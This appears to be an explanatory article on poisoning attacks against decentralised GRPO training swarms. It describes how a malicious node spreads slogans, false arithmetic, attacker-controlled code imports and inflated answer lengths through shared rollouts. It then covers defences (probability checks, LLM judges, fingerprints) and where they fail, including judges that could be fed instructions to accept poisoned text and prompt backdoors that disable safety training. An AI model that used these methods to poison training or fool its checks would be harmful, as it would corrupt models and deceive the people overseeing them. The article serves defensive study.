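Amico and colleagues tested this on eight copies of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects for 2,000 rounds. Each node trained on eight samples per round:

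| Own samples | Samples from peers | Total reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.8 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854.4 | 52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.3 | 94% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.9 | 68% |

Part of the gain may have come from selecting answers rather than sharing them. Nodes that shared could discard uninformative answers and replace them with others from a large pool, while nodes that learned alone had to use every answer they produced. In the open demonstration, the same type of model did better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, but a stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing.

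Habits spread through the swarm very quickly. Amico and colleagues at first gave an extra reward for correct formatting but soon removed it, because the right format reached all nodes almost immediately without it. Although a slogan doesn't help a node earn the ordinary reward as correct formatting does, it can spread in the same way if it appears in answers that earn the reward.

If one of the eight nodes were malicious, it would supply a seventh of the samples an honest node gets from its peers. That would be about 7% of the honest node's training data when four of its eight samples come from peers, and about 11% when six do. The share would be higher if more of the malicious node's samples survived the first step, which the attacker could arrange by including both correct and wrong answers to every question so that no advantage was zero.

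### One score for every token

SAPO's experiments used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that became popular after researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. In a group of G answers to the same question, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward, usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving out refinements that limit the size of each step, training then increases

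(1/G) Σ_i (1/|a_i|) Σ_t ρ_{i,t} A_i

where |a_i| is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ_{i,t} is the new probability of token t divided by its old one. The advantage has no index t, so every token in an answer receives the same score. If the final result is correct, training makes the whole text more likely, including any part that had nothing to do with the result.

Suppose a group has 12 answers. Three are poisoned and correct, three are honest and correct, and six are wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so every correct answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Half of the encouragement therefore goes to poisoned text. The next table varies the number of correct honest answers while the three poisoned ones stay correct:

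| Correct answers among the nine honest ones | Advantage of each poisoned answer | Poisoned share of the encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 9 | 0 | No training takes place |

Poisoning therefore works best on hard questions and early in training, when honest models rarely succeed. Honest sharing also helps most in these situations.

The rule doesn't discount text that the model considered improbable. When a node treats a peer's answer as its own, ρ starts at 1 for every token. The effect on a token's internal score is then proportional to A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's current probability. With an advantage of 1, this value is 0.999 for a slogan's opening word with a probability of 0.1%, and 0.05 for an ordinary word with a probability of 95%. The slogan is also the same in every poisoned answer, so its effects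 add up, whereas honest answers vary in their wording.

Once a model puts the slogan in all its answers, correct and wrong, the encouragement and discouragement of the slogan roughly cancel out, so the reward doesn't train the model to drop it.

### What one malicious node can teach

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this weakness with four nodes, one of them malicious. They describe their attacks as the first on decentralised GRPO. The nodes trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on either school mathematics or mathematical problems solved by writing code. Each round covered 32 questions with 12 answers each, and the results are averages over five runs.

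In some tests, all nodes answered the same questions, so the attacker wrote three of the 12 answers to each. In others, every node chose its own questions and wrote all 12 answers to each.

| Attack | Who chose the questions | Effect on honest nodes within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting "All hail to the thief" into the reasoning | All nodes together | Almost 100% of answers contained it after 40 rounds |
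| Teaching that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 equal 5 | Each node | About 90% success |
| Importing a code library that the attacker could control | All nodes together | Just over 50% success |
| Making answers needlessly long | Each node | Answers more than doubled in length |

The arithmetic attack shows why a correct result is poor evidence of a sound answer. In one poisoned answer, two cartons of milk at $2 each cost $5, but the next line adds $4 to the bill and reaches the correct total, so the answer earns the full reward. An honest model that learns the false equation carries the 5 through its calculation and gets the wrong result. The honest models' accuracy fell sharply on test questions that involved such sums.

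The 90% figure understates the damage because Blagoev and colleagues counted only answers of exactly 5. Some models had learned that 2 + 2 isn't 4 but replaced 4 with a number other than 5.

The code attack was less successful partly because the models often solved problems without the library's functions. It could still be the most harmful, because the library's owner could add malicious behaviour after people started using the trained model. A node's owner might notice the attack earlier, since it significantly reduced the honest models' training rewards.

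Hiding the answer key from the attacker doesn't help much. Blagoev and colleagues had the attacker solve each question several times and assume that the most common answer was correct. The slogan and length attacks worked as well as they had with the answer key.

An attacker has more control when nodes choose their own questions, because it writes every answer to the questions it chooses. The arithmetic attack, run in this setting, lost little strength as the malicious share fell, whereas the slogan attack, run with all nodes answering the same questions, failed when that share was very small. If a fraction f of the answers in a group is poisoned and correct and the rest are wrong, the total push towards the poison is proportional to √(f(1 − f)). This push peaks when half the answers are poisoned and is still 80% as strong when one fifth are. An attacker that writes the whole group would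 therefore do best to make half of its answers wrong.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer. The length attack was more effective on these models. All the models were small, and the reward checked only the final result, so the success rates may not apply to much larger models or stricter rewards.

### Checking token probabilities

Blagoev and colleagues tried penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common way to limit how much a model changes. At the two strengths they tested, the penalty barely slowed the slogan attack and made honest learning worse. They also chose not to reject answers with unusual rewards, because a model new to a task needs the rare answer that succeeds.

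Their first proposed defence uses the model's probabilities. The models in the experiment chose each token from the 50 most likely, so a receiver can run a peer's answer through its model once and reject the answer if any token falls outside the top 50. This is much faster than writing an answer, because the model can check all the tokens together.

The check stopped the slogan and the unwanted code. It mostly missed the false arithmetic, because "5" is a plausible enough continuation of "2 + 2 =" to be in the top 50. *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's own summary of the research, reports that the check caught only about 20% of answers with false arithmetic. The check also failed against needlessly long answers, because the honest model had written every token of them. The attacker had that model write 80 answers to each question and submitted the longest one with the highest reward.

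The receiver also needs the same model and weights as the sender. In a swarm like SAPO, where models differ, an unlikely answer may simply come from a different model.

If nodes ran identical models, they could check each answer by reproducing it exactly from a published random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). Blagoev and colleagues suggest that this could be a perfect defence but didn't build it. The protocol would have to assign the seed, because an attacker who could choose it could try many seeds and submit the answer they liked best.

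Exact reproduction is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method that repeats the model's calculation with shared randomness and tolerates such differences. It detects even subtle changes to how a provider runs a model. The method hasn't been tested with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check.

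### A second model as judge

The other defence works when nodes have different models. A separate language model judges whether each answer is logically correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. If it rejects an answer, that answer's reward becomes 0.

Blagoev and colleagues used a judge with 14 billion parameters that wrote out its criticism before deciding. They measured how often different judges accepted poisoned answers and good solutions from the mathematics dataset. The last row is a calculation for a group in which half the correct answers are poisoned with the slogan, as in the earlier example:

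| | 14B, written reasoning | 14B, decision only | 7B, written reasoning | 32B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers with the slogan | 3.75% | 86% | 38% | 37% |
| Accepted answers with false arithmetic | 1.54% | 19.44% | 7.4% | 1.23% |
| Accepted honest answers | 74.75% | 95% | 83.2% | 96% |
| Share of accepted answers that contain the slogan | 5% | 48% | 31% | 28% |

Written reasoning made the 14B judge much better at catching the slogan, but the judge also rejected a quarter of the honest answers. The larger 32B judge was the most accurate on arithmetic but often failed to mention the slogan. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

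Setting an answer's reward to 0 trains the model against that answer instead of just removing it from the group. Suppose the judge rejects all three poisoned answers in the group of 12 and one of the three correct honest ones. The two remaining correct answers each have an advantage of +2.24, and all the others have −0.45. Training then discourages the slogan, but also the correct honest answer that the judge rejected.

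In the training experiments, the judge completely stopped the slogan and the unwanted code, but models still learned the false arithmetic for about 50 rounds before unlearning it. The code result comes from a later version of the work. In the version that Gensyn summarised, the researchers had not yet used the judge successfully on code.

The judge didn't stop needlessly long answers, because a long answer can be correct and relevant throughout. Blagoev and colleagues recommend a token limit suited to each task. None of their attackers knew about the defences or tried to evade them. This is a serious gap, particularly for the judge, because the attacker writes the text the judge reads and could include instructions telling the judge to accept it.

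Using the model being trained as its own judge would save computation, but it failed. The models were rewarded for their answers but not for correct verdicts, so they learned to accept everything. Scoring each token separately would address the underlying weakness, because training could then discourage the slogan and still reward the rest of the answer. But this would require a judge that already understood the task well enough to assess every step.

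### Verifying untrusted workers

Some systems avoid part of the problem by training a single model and letting outsiders only write its rollouts. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters this way. Anyone could contribute a computer, but the company Prime Intellect controlled the computers that updated the model and those that checked the rollouts. Because everyone was supposed to use the same weights, the checks could be stricter than in SAPO:

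- **Model.** The worker sends a compact fingerprint of the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates token probabilities. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints.
- **Sampling.** The validator looks for signs that a different model chose the tokens. If an answer ends before the maximum length, it must end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1. This prevents workers from saving money by cutting answers short.
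- **Questions.** A formula based on the worker's address and the training step determines which questions it must answer, so it can't select easy ones.
- **Values.** Reported rewards and advantages must fall within set limits.

Validators checked a random sample of the work, usually within a minute. A worker that failed a check was removed and penalized. Producing the fingerprints slowed workers by about 1%.

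*TOPLOC* (2025) introduced the fingerprint method and reports that it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests without a false alarm. However, a fingerprint only shows which model processed a text, which may not be the model that wrote it. A worker could write a poisoned answer by hand, run it through the correct model and send a valid fingerprint, and only the sampling check could then reveal the deception.

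Assigning questions would make the arithmetic attack harder, because the attacker couldn't choose problems that involve 2 + 2. The limits on values would protect less, since they wouldn't catch a worker that reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer.

INTELLECT-2 also has an accidental defence against needlessly long answers. To let users control how long the model reasons, Jaghouar and colleagues included a target length in each question and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below it. An answer 2,000 tokens too long would lose 0.6 of the 1-point reward for a correct result, and one about 3,300 tokens too long would lose all of it. They didn't test this against an attacker.

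Fingerprint checks have already failed to stop tampering on one paid network. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a system in which outside workers generated rollouts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Early in the deployment, workers found ways to pass the fingerprint check with text that the correct model hadn't written in full. Some of this tampering made the trained model's answers much shorter, because the model no longer needed to reason its way to a result. The workers were presumably seeking payment rather than trying to sabotage the model, but it still learned from the altered text.

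The developers responded by checking the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, both overall and near the beginning. The main measure is the tenth percentile, the probability below which the least likely tenth of tokens fall. This should catch answers from a different model or with a heavily edited opening, but one false "5" in a 400-token answer would hardly change the percentile. Honest answers sometimes fail too, so the system bans a worker only if a significant fraction of its sampled answers fail. A worker could therefore poison an occasional answer without being banned.

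The system also recalculated rewards, which closes the gap left by INTELLECT-2's limits on values. But to avoid delays, it trained on trusted workers' rollouts before it had finished checking them. A cheating worker could therefore influence training for one six-minute period, or about three updates, before being banned for about two hours. Templar Research reports that this didn't destabilise training. Three updates are far fewer than the 20 to 40 rounds that the slogan attack needed, so poison that passes the checks is a bigger concern than poison the system detects late.

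Payment rose with the fourth power of a worker's share of the output. A worker that split itself into two equal identities would earn about an eighth as much in total, which discourages fake identities. The rule also favours a few very large suppliers. The top worker produced more than 7,000 rollouts per period, compared with 128 from one standard machine, so a single dishonest supplier could affect a lot of the training data.

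Keeping weights identical across the internet takes a lot of bandwidth, but this is changing. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of a model's weights stay the same after each update at the precision workers use. Sending only the changes reduced an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and workers could still reconstruct the weights exactly. Miahi and Belilovsky tested the method in a live deployment over the public internet, with fingerprint checks like those in grail-v0. The smaller updates make probability checks practical for more systems, but not for swarms whose members want to train different models.

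The future of the Bittensor deployment is uncertain. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported in April that the deployment's developer, Covenant AI, was leaving the network. Covenant AI alleged that one of Bittensor's co-founders still controlled the network.

### Sharing methods and attacks from 2026

The newest sharing methods differ in how much they expose a learner to poisoned text. In Mutual RL, Liu and colleagues got the best balance of stability and learning when a model that had failed a question adopted a peer's correct answer. Trusting a peer is also riskiest in this case, because the learner has no correct answer of its own to offset a poisoned one. The verifier checks the final result but not the reasoning behind it.

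Sharing only rewards is much safer. Suppose a learner gets six of 12 answers right, and a peer falsely reports 12 perfect scores. When the learner calculates its advantages from all 24 rewards, the advantage of its correct answers falls from +1 to +0.58 and that of its wrong ones from −1 to −1.73. The false scores distort the size of the updates, but they can't make the learner favour wrong answers over correct ones, and the learner receives no text from the peer.

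HACPO, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method for models of different sizes or families, gives less weight to answers that the learner would have been unlikely to write, but it averages this likelihood over the whole answer. Suppose a 400-token answer contains a five-token slogan, and the learner gives each slogan token a probability of one in 10,000 while the sender gives each a probability of one. If the two models assign equal probabilities to all the other tokens, the answer still keeps 89% of its weight, or 79% with HACPO's additional discount at a strength of α = 1. The discount suits differences between honest models but offers little protection against a short insertion.

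Shared questions can also be dangerous. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the prompts used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which SAPO uses. The backdoor disables a model's safety training and has almost no effect on its performance during training. SAPO nodes broadcast questions along with their answers, so a malicious node could try to spread such prompts, although the attack in the paper doesn't involve sharing between peers.

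Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, consider GRPO robust to poisoned preference data (records of which answers people prefer) when one trusted organisation runs the training. They cite the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues, in which untrusted nodes supply the answers, as an exception. Their own experiments, on other training methods, show that poison from two stages can combine. In one pipeline, neither poisoned examples in the first stage nor poisoned preferences in the second had much effect alone, but together they produced a working backdoor. A node may join a swarm with a model that somebody else has trained, so tests that poison only the shared rollouts could underestimate the risk.
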